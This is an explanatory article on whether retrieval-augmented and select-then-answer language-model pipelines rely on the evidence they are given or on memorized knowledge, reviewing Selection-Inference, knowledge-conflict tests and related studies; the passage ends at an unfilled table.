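# When language models answer from memory instead of the evidence they are given

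## What an evidence bottleneck promises and what it leaves open

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of question answering in which a search component finds relevant text and a language model writes an answer with that text in its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system drew on two stores of knowledge. The first, which they called non-parametric memory, was an index of Wikipedia in 21 million passages of 100 words, from which a retriever picked those that best matched the question. The second, which they called parametric memory, was the answering model's roughly 400 million parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts), which already held many facts. Parametric knowledge, or simply memory, means the facts that a model learned in training and can state without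 being shown them.

Closely related extract-then-answer systems start from a given document, select a few words or sentences, and answer from those. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) describes two stages, in which a "rationalizer" selects part of the input and a "predictor" produces the output from that part alone. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych give a typical example in *Why do you think that?* (2020). The claim to check is that Joan Crawford has had four marriages, the document is a biographical passage, and the sentence "Crawford married four times" is enough to settle the claim.

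In either design, the selection is the text the pipeline passes on, and the answerer is the model that turns that text into an answer. A pipeline has an evidence bottleneck if the answerer receives the selection but no other source text.

People want the answer to rest on the selection because a reader who doubts it can then check three sentences instead of three hundred pages, and an operator can correct or update the system by editing documents, without retraining it. Lewis and colleagues tested this kind of update on 82 political offices whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018, using questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" With an index from the right year, the system named the right leader in 70 percent of cases for 2016 and 68 percent for 2018. With the wrong year's index, accuracy fell to 12 percent for the 2016 leaders and 4 percent for the 2018 ones.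 The weights were the same throughout, so the drop came from changing the documents.

An evidence bottleneck is also meant to explain predictions. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) argues that a snippet counts as a faithful explanation of a prediction because the predictor had no other text available. Glockner and colleagues call their models "faithful by design" on similar grounds. The promise has changed little since then. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of RAG systems, describes their responses as "both grounded and explainable".

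### What the bottleneck guarantees

A formula makes the promise easier to examine. Let Q be the question, S the selection and w the answerer's weights. The answer A is then

A = f(Q, S; w)

where f stands for whatever computation the model performs. Let D be the full source text. D does not appear on the right-hand side. So if Q, S and w stay fixed, no change to the unselected part of D can change A. This needs no experiment; it holds by construction, for any answerer, good or bad. (One pipeline, Selection-Inference, goes further and keeps even Q from its inference step.)

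Most language models pick their words partly at random, so the bottleneck guarantees the probabilities of the possible answers, not the answer itself. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) ran 147 pairs of identical prompts through a small Llama model at a low randomness setting, and the two answers matched word for word in only 88.4 percent of pairs. The randomness did not favor either set of answers, though, with 115 correct in one and 114 in the other.

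A more serious problem is how S is chosen. The selector processes all of D, so editing a sentence that never reaches the answerer can still change which sentences do. The choice itself can also carry information. Suppose a film-review classifier's selector and predictor are trained together. The selector could learn to pass a comma for every good review and a full stop for every bad one, and the predictor could learn the code. The predictor would receive only the selection, but the selection would not explain why a review was classified as good or bad. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) lists leakage of this general kind among the known risks of training extractor and predictor together. The system in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* trains the two separately, which removes the opportunity to learn a shared code.

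Glockner and colleagues say they achieve faithfulness by keeping only the selected sentences, but this may separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. They recommend showing users the evidence in its original context.

### What the weights can supply

None of this applies to the weights, w. They are the source of the problem because they hold facts about the world, though the semicolon in the formula makes them look like a constant that can be ignored.

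The simplest way to find out which facts a model has in memory is to ask it questions without evidence. The answer it gives with no evidence selected is its closed-book answer. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, follow earlier work in counting a question as "known" if the model's closed-book answer is correct. Many questions can be known in this sense. Lewis and colleagues report that a model with 11 billion parameters and no access to documents correctly answered 34.5 percent of a standard set of search-engine questions, compared with 44.5 percent for their best retrieval system. Their own system also correctly answered 11.8 percent of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. A system that can only copy from the documents would score zero on these questions. Some of the correct answers may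 come from clues in the passages, but others surely come from memory, and Lewis and colleagues list the figure as an advantage of their method.

The weights may even contain the text that the bottleneck is supposed to withhold. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 50-token passages from 200 books (a token is a word or piece of a word) and computed the probability each model assigned to the exact next 50 tokens. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *1984*, and the researchers extracted a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few words. If a pipeline selects three sentences of *1984* and passes them to that model, the guarantee still literally holds, because editing the novel in the document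 store does not change A as long as those three sentences stay the same. But the rest of the novel can still influence A through the weights, w.

A model can bypass the evidence through habits learned in training as well as through remembered facts. Glockner and colleagues tested their fact-checking models on a set of claims whose wording does not give away whether they are true. The version trained without marked evidence scored about 90 on the ordinary test and about 65 on this set. It could indicate that it had used the claim alone, with no sentence from the document, but it rarely did. The claim's wording therefore probably partly determined many decisions for which the system displayed a sentence as its reason.

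### Three ways around the selection

This invented example shows the different ways memory can get past the bottleneck. In every case the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the answer is "Canberra", and only the selection changes.

| Selection | Answer | Kind of bypass |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | Canberra | override |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | Canberra | ignoring |
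| "The capital of Australia lies between Sydney and Melbourne." | Canberra | silent supplementation |

The Sydney passage creates a knowledge conflict, because the selection contradicts the model's closed-book answer. Override occurs when the model gives the remembered answer anyway. Here that answer is true, which serves somebody who only wants to know the capital, but not somebody who wants to know what the documents contain or an operator who has just updated them. Experiments on such conflicts often report a memorization ratio, the share of remembered answers among those that match either the memory or the passage.

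In the Canberra example, the answer is true, the passage supports it, and a footnote citing the passage would pass any check. Yet the model may have ignored the passage, meaning that it would have answered "Canberra" whatever the selection contained, even a passage about Sydney or an unrelated topic. An inspector cannot detect this from Q, S and A alone, because a model that read the passage carefully would have given the same answer. The inspector has to run the model again on a different selection to see what f does with other values of S.

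The evidence a model is given probably agrees with its memory most of the time. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that conflicts between the two, which are common in artificial test sets, are rare in the text that real systems retrieve. A model that ignores its evidence could therefore go unnoticed for a long time if it can answer the questions from memory.

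The third passage is true and helpful but does not name the capital, and many towns lie between Sydney and Melbourne. The model has added a fact that the selection lacks, without marking it as an addition. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) give a real example in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o four short sentences about the Boeing 717's engines and seating and asked it to tell them about the aircraft "with this information". The reply repeated the four facts and added that the aircraft seats up to 117 passengers. Across nine models, with 30 or more sentences of context, about a third of the statements in the replies did not follow from the context. This figure needs some care because an automatic classifier sorted the statements, invented statements count the same as remembered ones, and the prompt did not forbid outside knowledge.

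Whether supplementation is a fault depends on what people want from the system. The ideal system of Shaier and colleagues gives the true answer when the passage is irrelevant but the system could answer the question unaided. An evidence bottleneck is for people who would rather be told that the passage does not settle the question. Both groups could accept a system that answers "Canberra" and adds that the answer came from outside the passage. For checking, then, most of the harm comes from failing to disclose that the answer came from elsewhere.

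Researchers disagree about how much memory gets past the selection in practice. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, write that RAG models frequently answer from memory instead of the retrieved context, and *SPARK* (2026) starts from a similar complaint. By contrast, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, found that six models did not use their memorized knowledge in more than 60 percent of cases on scientific questions, even though the prompts told them to use it. Fasolino's Llama model declined to answer in all 147 runs when it was told to answer only from the context and given three true but off-topic passages. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, it had answered 83.7 percent correctly. This result refutes any claim that memory always gets through, but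 it shows little more than that because it covers one small model and 37 distinct questions. The studies also differ in models, instructions and kinds of passage, any of which could affect the result.

### Four readings of the claim

"Reasons only from the selection" can mean at least four things, and a pipeline may satisfy one of them and fail the next.

On the weakest reading, an evidence bottleneck means only that the answerer receives no evidence beyond the selection. Anyone who can inspect the prompt can verify this, and the bottleneck alone guarantees nothing more. An answerer that outputs "Canberra" for every selection meets this condition, even though its answer doesn't depend on what was selected.

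A stronger reading requires sensitivity, meaning that the answer changes when the selection changes, at least where the change bears on the question. Shaier and colleagues make this one of their desiderata. If someone replaces the answer in a passage with a different one, the ideal system gives the replacement, whether or not it had the original in memory, because in their view relevant context should always take priority over memory. The always-Canberra machine fails this test. But sensitivity alone is a weak requirement, since a system can react to the wrong things. Among the 15 systems they tested, noise such as random strings next to the passage cut accuracy by up to 93 percent, so answers also changed in response to irrelevant input.

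Support also requires that the answer follow from the selection. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a test that people can apply. A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The test compares two texts and doesn't examine how the model arrived at the second, so "Canberra" passes with the Canberra passage even when the model ignored it. If support held for every possible selection, the answer would have to be sensitive to the selection, since the Sydney passage supports only "Sydney". Finding support on a single selection doesn't establish that sensitivity.

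On the strongest reading, an evidence bottleneck promises that no remembered fact contributed to the answer. A model can fail this requirement even when a passage supports its answer. Suppose the selected evidence contains two passages, one naming Sydney as Australia's capital and one naming Canberra. The second passage supports the answer "Canberra", but if the model preferred that passage because it matched a fact stored in its weights, the answer still depended on memory.

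No reader could meet this last standard if it were taken literally. Understanding any passage takes word meanings, grammar and common sense, and a model has all of these from training, in the same weights as its facts. No one has a clean way to separate the facts from the rest. Augenstein reports that her group could remove most neurons from the layers where earlier work had located factual knowledge without changing a model's predictions much.

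The reading therefore needs a limit. A reasonable one permits language, arithmetic and common sense, but excludes particular facts about the things the question asks about. Two examples from Rashkin and colleagues show how it applies. In the first, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, and the statement is that he was 25 when the album came out. This is within the limit because it takes only subtraction and a guess about who "his" refers to. In the second, a passage gives the running times of three films, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes in all. The sum is right, but the passage does not mention that those three films make up the trilogy. The reader has to remember that fact, so the statement is outside the limit, though many people would add the numbers without noticing that they had used it.

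## Selection-Inference: an inference step that never sees the question

A model that does not know the question can hardly answer it from memory. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a pipeline based on this idea in two papers. One model picks a few statements from a given text, and another draws a conclusion from them without seeing the question. The pipeline then adds the conclusion to the text for the next round. The researchers come close to claiming that no remembered fact contributes to the answer, which is the strongest reading of an evidence bottleneck.

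### The prompted version

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, wanted to improve logical reasoning. They had tried DeepMind's Gopher language models on 50 tasks and found that the models coped fairly well with a single logical step but badly with several in a row. Their framework therefore breaks a problem into single steps and splits each step in two. With Q and w again standing for the question and the weights, let C be the context, a list of statements that contains everything needed for the answer, often with irrelevant ones mixed in. A round then consists of

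S = select(Q, C; w)

F = infer(S; w)

and the new statement F joins C for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the last F is the answer. Q is missing from the inference line, so the inference model cannot aim at an answer. The weights are still there.

When the researchers let the model write its selection freely, it often made up facts. Instead, they had it compute how probable each sentence of the context was as the next part of the selection, and took the most probable one. A selection could now contain only sentences from the context or conclusions from earlier rounds, so they concluded that the model "cannot bypass the selection to compute its answer".

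The experiments used an off-the-shelf model with 7 billion parameters and five worked examples in each prompt. On ten reasoning tasks, the model averaged 58.75 percent inside the framework, 2.94 percent when it answered directly, and 41.32 percent when it wrote out its reasoning first. A model 40 times larger reached 44.03 percent with written reasoning.

One of the ten tasks is relevant to memory because its contexts can contradict common knowledge. A typical context states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Gertrude is a wolf, and the question is what Gertrude fears. The framework was the only system to answer every question of this kind correctly. Creswell and colleagues suspected that their largest model might still rely on remembered facts, such as sheep being afraid of wolves, but they left that for later work. The result is encouraging, but the conflict is an easy one because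 the inference step only has to take "mice" from "wolves are afraid of mice" and apply it to Gertrude, about whom the model has nothing in memory.

### The fine-tuned version

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately for each job in the pipeline and added parts for stopping and for search. Their main example is a school science question about which of four measures would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The options are giving pilots performance feedback, giving passengers flight information, adding aircraft, and adding runways. The context has three statements:

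- runways are one type of pathway that planes use
- airports have runways
- more pathways in an area usually mean less traffic congestion there

The selector receives the question and the context, in which each statement has a label such as "sent 0". It outputs labels, and a program replaces them with the matching statements and discards any other output. In the example, it selects the two statements about runways. The inference model receives only those statements and outputs the conclusion that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes.

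A model called the halter then receives the question and this conclusion, followed by "Do you know the answer?" The conclusion doesn't mention congestion, so the pipeline runs another round. The selector combines the new conclusion with the statement about pathways and congestion, and the inference model writes that as the number of runways at an airport increases, congestion usually decreases. This time the halter answers yes. A second prompt then gives it only the latest conclusion and the four options, without the question, and it chooses the closest match, which is more runways. If the halter never answers yes within a set number of rounds, the pipeline returns "Unknown". The prompted version could not abstain, and on true-or-false puzzles it answered "False" whenever none of its conclusions matched the statement in question.

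The selector chooses partly at random, so one question can lead to many chains of reasoning, or traces. A value function, another trained language model, estimates the probability that the latest step of a trace is "correct", meaning that it is logically valid and lies on the shortest path to the solution. The pipeline generates several candidate steps, keeps the traces with the highest scores, extends each in several ways, and repeats. This search raised accuracy on the science questions from 72.4 to 83.2 percent when the context held only relevant facts, and from 55.9 to 72.9 percent when it also held distractors.

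On the science questions, the parts receive the following:

| Part | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | question, options, context | labels of statements |
| Inference model | selected statements | one new statement |
| Halter, first prompt | question, options, latest inference | yes or no |
| Halter, second prompt | options, latest inference | one of the options |
| Value function | question, options, context, trace so far | a score |

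Creswell and Shanahan trained each part separately and never trained the whole pipeline to produce correct answers. The selector and the inference model therefore could not develop a private code like the punctuation marks in the film-review example.

### The assumption behind the guarantee

Creswell and Shanahan claim that, once the halter finds enough information, the model "cannot rely on knowledge embedded in its weights" and has to depend on the trace. Using definitions from formal logic, they also guarantee that the trace is valid if the inference model reasons correctly. A valid trace is connected, meaning that every selected statement comes from the context or an earlier inference, and all its steps are correct, meaning that each inference follows logically from its selection. The labels ensure connectedness, but correctness is an assumption, and the researchers say they cannot guarantee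 it for every step.

As an argument that the method protects against memory, this is mostly circular, because it assumes that each inference is correct. Suppose the selection is "The capital of Australia lies between Sydney and Melbourne", and the inference model writes "Canberra lies between Sydney and Melbourne". The model can add the name from memory without seeing the question, because the words "capital of Australia" are enough of a cue. The inference doesn't follow from the selection, so assuming correct inferences excludes this kind of error without showing that the method prevents it. Once the sentence about Canberra has joined the context, later steps can select it, and the trace still counts as connected.

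Hiding the question works better against ignoring. An inference model that sees only the selection cannot ignore it and still reliably answer correctly, because the selection is its only clue to what the question is about. Hiding the question should also make override less likely, though a selection that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia could still lead the model to replace "Sydney" with "Canberra".

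The inference model's accuracy depends on the material. ProofWriter is a set of artificial puzzles with rules such as "If something is cold then it is quiet", so memorized facts don't help. When Creswell and Shanahan gave the model valid selections from these puzzles, it produced the expected statement at least 99.9 percent of the time. In practice, selections are not always valid. In one puzzle from the earlier paper, Erin is white if she is smart and rough, but the selection establishes only that she is green and rough. The model still concluded that she is white.

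EntailmentBankQA, the set of science questions that includes the runway example, is where remembered facts could help. Only 64 percent of the inferences on it passed an automatic test of similarity to the reference inference. The test compares wording and meaning, not logic, so it probably fails some good inferences and passes some bad ones. Still, the assumption is best supported by the results on the puzzles, where a model has the fewest remembered facts to use.

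### Answering with the wrong context

Creswell and Shanahan also tested whether answers depended on the context. On EntailmentBankQA, they replaced each question's context with one from another question. On ProofWriter, they kept the rules a problem needed but removed the facts, so no valid proof was possible. A system that relies on its context should do badly in both cases.

They compared their pipeline, without search, with two models that see the question throughout. Proof + Answer writes a whole proof and then an answer. EntailmentWriter + Answer is an earlier proof-writing model that they extended to answer questions. The table gives the percentage of questions each system answered correctly.

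| System | Science, right context | Science, random context | Puzzles, rules and facts | Puzzles, rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference with halter | 72.4 | 9.4 | 78.3 | 29.5 |
| Proof + Answer | 64.6 | 30.0 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 50.0 | 23.0 | 53.5 | 53.4 |

Creswell and Shanahan take the scores with random contexts as a sign that the comparison models were "cheating" by answering from their weights, while their own pipeline mostly wasn't, but a model that remembered no science could have produced these scores by guessing. The science questions they print have four options each. If the whole set does, guessing would get 25 percent right, which is close to both 30.0 and 23.0. A closed-book test would have shown how many of the questions a model of this size knew, but the paper does not include one.

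Guessing does not explain the pipeline's 9.4 percent either, because that score is far below chance. The score is probably so low because the pipeline often abstained. It could answer "Unknown", which counts as wrong, and the comparison models had no such option. The researchers do not report how often the pipeline abstained when it had a random context, so the score could reflect either guessing or memory. The pipeline would get about 9.4 percent right if it answered 38 percent of the questions and guessed every time, or if it answered only 10 percent and got nearly all of them right from memory.

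A low score also doesn't require hiding the question. Fasolino's small Llama model had the question in its prompt throughout, and it scored zero because it declined to answer every time it got off-topic passages. An instruction and a way to decline were enough to produce that score, though it can't be compared directly with 9.4 because the models and questions differ.

Creswell and Shanahan also say that cheating or chance could account for less than 12.5 percent of their pipeline's accuracy. The ratio is actually 13.0 percent (9.4 divided by 72.4), but the bigger problem is treating it as an upper limit. When the context is random and the halter answers "No", the pipeline never reaches the prompt that contains the options, so the model's memory of them cannot affect the answer. With the right context, the halter usually answers "Yes" and the options appear, so memory could contribute more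 in normal use than it did in the test.

On the puzzles, the pipeline correctly abstained on 69.7 percent of the problems when it had no facts available. Strangely, about 97 percent of the answers it did give were right (29.5 percent of all problems, out of the 30.3 percent it answered). Guessing on true-or-false questions would have got half of them right.

So the correct answers must have come from something other than a valid proof. The researchers warn that the comparison models can guess answers from the rules themselves. If the question is whether Anne is kind, and the only rule about kindness ends "then it is not kind", then "False" is probably the right answer. Their own pipeline seems to have benefited from the same clue, perhaps through the selector and the halter, which both see the question on these puzzles. World knowledge played no part, because Anne is invented, but the result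 still counts against their view that the structure forces the pipeline to reason its way to an answer. EntailmentWriter's scores are little help here, because it was close to chance even with all the facts, so removing them could hardly lower its scores.

Neither test used a context that contradicted what the model knew. A context about ice cubes does not help answer a question about airports, but it does not contradict anything the model remembers about airports. The tests therefore provide no evidence about override, and the earlier paper's examples about wolves and mice remain the closest thing to a test of it.

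The traces give better evidence for hiding the question, which leaves the model no particular answer to steer its inferences toward. EntailmentWriter also refers to statements by label, so it rarely makes up the facts it selects, but it is given the question when it writes its inferences. On the puzzles, it often produced a statement that answered the question but did not follow from anything. In one trace, it concluded that the cat is nice from the rule that all nice things are young and the fact that the cow is nice.

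Hiding the question also seems to do little harm to accuracy. On the science questions, Selection-Inference scored 83.2 percent without distractors and 72.9 percent with them. A version that writes its proofs with the question in view, and uses the same kind of halter and search, scored 82.9 and 76.2 percent. That version made up facts in 40 percent of the problems with distractors, compared with none for Selection-Inference, but the labels alone could explain that difference.

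### Where memory can still get in

The selector cannot add facts to the context, but its memory can affect which of the existing facts it selects. If one statement named Sydney as Australia's capital and another named Canberra, the selector could pass on only the one that matched its memory. The inference would then follow from the selection, but a reader of the trace could not tell why the Sydney statement had been left out.

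The value function raises the same worry. It takes the question and the options as input, and it is trained to favor steps on the path to the correct answer. It might therefore score a trace highly because the trace leads to an answer it already favors, even when another trace is just as logical. Search improved accuracy by 11 to 17 percentage points on the science questions. The tests with wrong contexts did not use search, so they cannot show how much of that gain came from better reasoning and how much from already knowing the answers.

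The halter's second prompt leaves out the question but includes the options, which can be informative. One question asks which type of air mass forms over the ocean near the equator, and the options are moist and warm, moist and cool, dry and warm, and dry and cool. The pipeline's last inference was that an air mass formed close to the ocean would be warm. "Moist and warm" and "dry and warm" fit that equally well, and the halter chose "moist and warm", which is correct.

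The context did state that such air is humid, but the halter isn't given the context. It may have guessed correctly, or the word "ocean" may have been enough for it to supply "moist" from memory. If it used memory, the pipeline gave a true answer that its context supported, but its last step depended on a fact the halter hadn't been given. Training encourages this, because the halter learns from worked solutions paired with the official answers. When the last line of a solution doesn't quite determine the answer, the halter learns to fill the gap correctly.

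Other traces suggest that the halter has little scientific knowledge, or does not use it reliably. In a question about how specialized cells protect the body, the last inference mentioned disease-causing microbes being destroyed, but the halter chose "creating recessive genes in the microbes" over "producing chemicals that destroy the microbes". Even with the reference proofs, it picked the right answer only 88.8 percent of the time.

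Leaving the question out of the second prompt also has a drawback. Suppose the third statement in the runway example were that congestion usually increases with the number of pathways. The last inference would be that more runways bring more congestion, and the closest option would still be "increasing the number of runways at the airport". Only the halter's first prompt, which includes the question, could stop the pipeline from giving that answer. So the correct answer in the original example doesn't show that the pipeline's output depends on the statement's claim about congestion.

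The inference model can also bring in outside material, as one published trace shows. The question was why fanning makes a wood fire burn hotter. The selected statements were that a fire burns more with more oxygen and that fanning increases the oxygen near the fire. From these, the inference model concluded that fanning increases "the amount of burning woodchips". Neither statement mentions wood, and the model could not see the question, so the woodchips must have come from its training. The pipeline added the conclusion to the context and selected it in the next round as if it had been there from the start. The detail did little harm, although the pipeline later chose the wrong option. A remembered fact about a person or a drug could enter in the same way.

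Anyone reading that trace can spot the woodchips because they appear in an inference but not in the selection before it. The trace contains no such sign for a choice made by the selector or the value function.

### Whether later pipelines hide the question

The idea of hiding the question from the inference step does not seem to have caught on in retrieval systems. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) describes the answering model's typical input as an instruction, the user's question and the retrieved passages, and *From Logs to Faults* (2026) gives the same template for a typical pipeline. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) presents a method for choosing better evidence, but its answering model still gets the question along with the documents, and the only safeguard against answering from memory is an instruction to use "only" the documents' contents.

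Some recent designs withhold other text from the answering step but still give it the question. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), a model collects evidence over several rounds and keeps notes on what it still needs. The final answer comes from a fresh call that leaves out those notes and any provisional answer. This prevents an early guess from influencing the final answer, but the call still includes the original question, which can prompt an answer from memory. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) separates a reasoning stage from an answering stage to find out which of the two sources of text an answer follows, and it gives the question to both stages.

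Unlike DeepMind's method, *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lets the model answer from memory. Its prompt tells the model to reason about the passages, extract the useful parts and then answer, or to answer from its own knowledge if none of this works. This permission may have no effect when the prompt is used only to extract evidence, because the output then stops before the answer, but the prompt was clearly not written to keep memory out.

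These six papers are not a survey, and other systems may well hide the question, but there are practical reasons not to. An inference model can do without the question when it receives two or three short statements, because only a few conclusions are worth drawing from them. Several long passages could support dozens of conclusions, and the model would need the question to pick the relevant one. The DeepMind pipeline also needed worked proofs for training, several model calls for each question, and a final halter that does receive the question.

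The most similar current work comes from research on whether a model's written reasoning affects its answers. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) have a model read a question and write out its reasoning, then remove the question and have the same model predict the answer from the reasoning alone. Training rewards reasoning that makes the correct answer more probable. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way scored 79.9 percent on harder school science questions, against 78.6 for a version that kept the question in view, but it scored lower than that version on math word problems (57.1 against 63.3) and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (55.5 against 68.7). When the researchers corrupted the reasoning, the probability of the right answer fell further than it did in the version that kept the question, so the answers depended more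 on the written reasoning.

Here the part that writes the reasoning and the part that answers train together, which brings back the risk of a private code. Viteri and colleagues reply that the reasoning also helped other models, including the much older GPT-2, which could hardly have decoded one. They also argue that a model cannot write down the answer at the start, because it can do too little computation while it reads a hard question. That is plausible for long sums, but less convincing for a fact the model already knows, which it can probably recall at once and put straight into the reasoning. On the science questions, the answerer cannot bypass the written text, but the writer has no documents to consult, so the facts in that text come from the question or from memory.

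## Swapping names in passages: the entity-substitution test of 2021

DeepMind tested its fine-tuned pipeline on contexts that did not contradict what the model had learned in training. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard way to create such a contradiction. Its main example is the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?", paired with a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The model answers "Germany". The researchers then replace "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage and ask again. The model still answers "Germany", although the answer given in the passage is now "Taiwan".

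The models were small by current standards, with between 60 million and 11 billion parameters. The researchers had fine-tuned them (trained them further) on a large set of questions with known answers. The input was a question and a passage, with no instruction about whether to trust the passage or memory when the two disagreed. The results are therefore mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the test.

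### How the swap works

The test starts from a question, its correct answer, and a passage containing that answer. A program checks whether the answer is a named entity of one of five types (person, date, number, organization or location) and discards the question if it isn't. The program also links the entity to its entry in Wikidata, a public database that lists other names for it. It then replaces every occurrence of the answer in the passage with a substitute, which becomes the new correct answer, and leaves the question unchanged.

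Longpre and colleagues choose the replacement in four ways, which they illustrate with the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" and a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates.

| Substitution | Source of the replacement | Example | Rated fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | an answer of the same type from the same question set | Mary Quant | 84% |
| Popularity | a Wikidata entity of the same type, with a chosen range of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% |
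| Type swap | an answer of a different type | the United Nations | 16% |
| Alias | another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% |

The fluency ratings come from people who graded 80 to 100 passages of each kind. They rated 98 percent of the unaltered passages fluent. Corpus substitution is the standard test. Type swaps are deliberately nonsensical and test whether a model rejects them.

Replacing a name with an alias does not change the facts in a passage, so either name counts as correct. But at least 15 percent of the answers on these passages matched neither. Some of the instability in the main test may therefore have little to do with conflicting facts.

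A question counts only if the model answered it correctly with the original passage. Otherwise, a wrong answer after the swap might only mean that the question was too hard. But a correct answer doesn't show that the model had memorized it, because the model may have copied "Germany" from the original passage. The model never has to answer without a passage, so the test cannot confirm that the passage conflicts with the model's memory.

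### What the memorization ratio leaves out

Longpre and colleagues summarize the outcome with the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a model correctly answers 100 questions. After the swap, it gives the original answer 18 times, the substitute 42 times, and something else 40 times. Its memorization ratio is 18 / (18 + 42), or 30 percent. A model that gave the original answer 30 times and the substitute 70 times would have the same ratio, even though it followed the passage 70 times instead of 42.

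Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, restate one of the 2021 results as 17 percent original answers and 47 percent substitutes, for a ratio of 27 percent. That ratio leaves out the other 36 percent of answers, which matched neither, although the model had answered all of those questions correctly before the swap.

Longpre and colleagues looked at 40 of these other answers after corpus substitution. Some were harmless, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", which a strict comparison counts as wrong. But nearly half were made up and did not appear in the passage. For example, when asked what "El Pollo Loco" means, the model answered "the oiled bird", although the altered passage gave the meaning as "Chile". The right answer is "The Crazy Chicken", so this looks more like a garbled memory than a misreading of the passage, but the ratio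 doesn't count it as memory.

A low ratio can also be misleading because, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, the model may never have known the original answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found clear cases of this when they ran a similar test on 31 models. Some of the smaller models almost never gave a book's real author when a sentence named a different one. Those models could not name a single author correctly without the sentence either, so the result does not show that they chose the text over memory.

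### When the models answered from memory

For most of their experiments, Longpre and colleagues used T5, a model that writes free-form answers. They trained one version on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine questions, and another on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. During training, each question came with one retrieved passage. For the test, the researchers instead supplied a passage known to contain the answer, either intact or altered.

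After corpus substitution, the Natural Questions model gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question set, and the NewsQA model up to 75 percent. The Natural Questions model rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and the NewsQA model gave it much less often.

The memorization ratio depended heavily on whether the answer had appeared in training. For the Natural Questions model, it was 29.5 percent on the questions used in training, 27.1 percent on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers had not. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their models and concluded that the memorization came almost entirely from fine-tuning. So these experiments mostly measured recall of answers from the question set, and much less the general knowledge a model gains from web text.

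Larger models relied on memory more. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15 percent for the smallest T5 to at least 50 percent for the largest, with no sign of leveling off. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same tendency in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their prompts made a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. Across all 31 models, the rank correlation between size and the share of remembered answers was 0.53, though model families differed widely.

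Part of this trend probably arises because larger models have learned more facts. The correlation was about 0.8 for book authors, which many small models had not learned at all, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which most of the models had learned. This may also explain part of the T5 results, since a model with 60 million parameters has less room to memorize its training answers.

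The popularity of the substitute also mattered. Longpre and colleagues took questions about people and replaced each answer with names from five bands of popularity. On familiar questions, the model gave the substitute more often when it was better known. When the substitute was obscure, the model more often gave the original answer or something else. This is a problem for anyone who relies on updating documents to keep a model's answers current, because a famous office-holder's successor may be little known.

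The model repeated the original answer more often for dates and numbers than for names. When a type swap replaced a familiar date or number with a name, the model gave the original answer at least 83 percent of the time. This figure appears to be a memorization ratio, so it probably excludes answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute. The model's behavior was arguably reasonable here, since a passage that answers "how many" with a person's name deserves some doubt. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this tendency could give such models some accidental protection against planted misinformation, at least when it is obviously false.

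They also compared the model's confidence before and after corpus substitution. On familiar questions, confidence was lower after the swap about 74 percent of the time, so a system could decline to answer when its confidence is low. But they note that this would replace wrong answers with no answers, and that the model would still be ignoring its passage.

### How the training passages affect memorization

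Longpre and colleagues also trained some models on passages that the retriever had ranked lower, instead of always using the top-ranked passage. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the higher the memorization ratio. A likely reason is that training rewards the correct answer even when the passage doesn't contain it, and the model can then produce that answer only by memorizing it. Training on passages that always contained the answer almost eliminated memorization, as did adding altered passages to the training data.

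Most systems of the time read several passages for each question, which makes it more likely that at least one contains the answer. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Fusion-in-Decoder, a version of T5 that can read up to 100 passages together. They replaced the answer in every retrieved passage that mentioned it. The table gives their results on Natural Questions, with the same number of passages in training and testing. All figures are percentages, and the "other" column is the percentage left after the original and substitute answers.

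| Passages | Retrieved text contains the answer | Original | Substitute | Other | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
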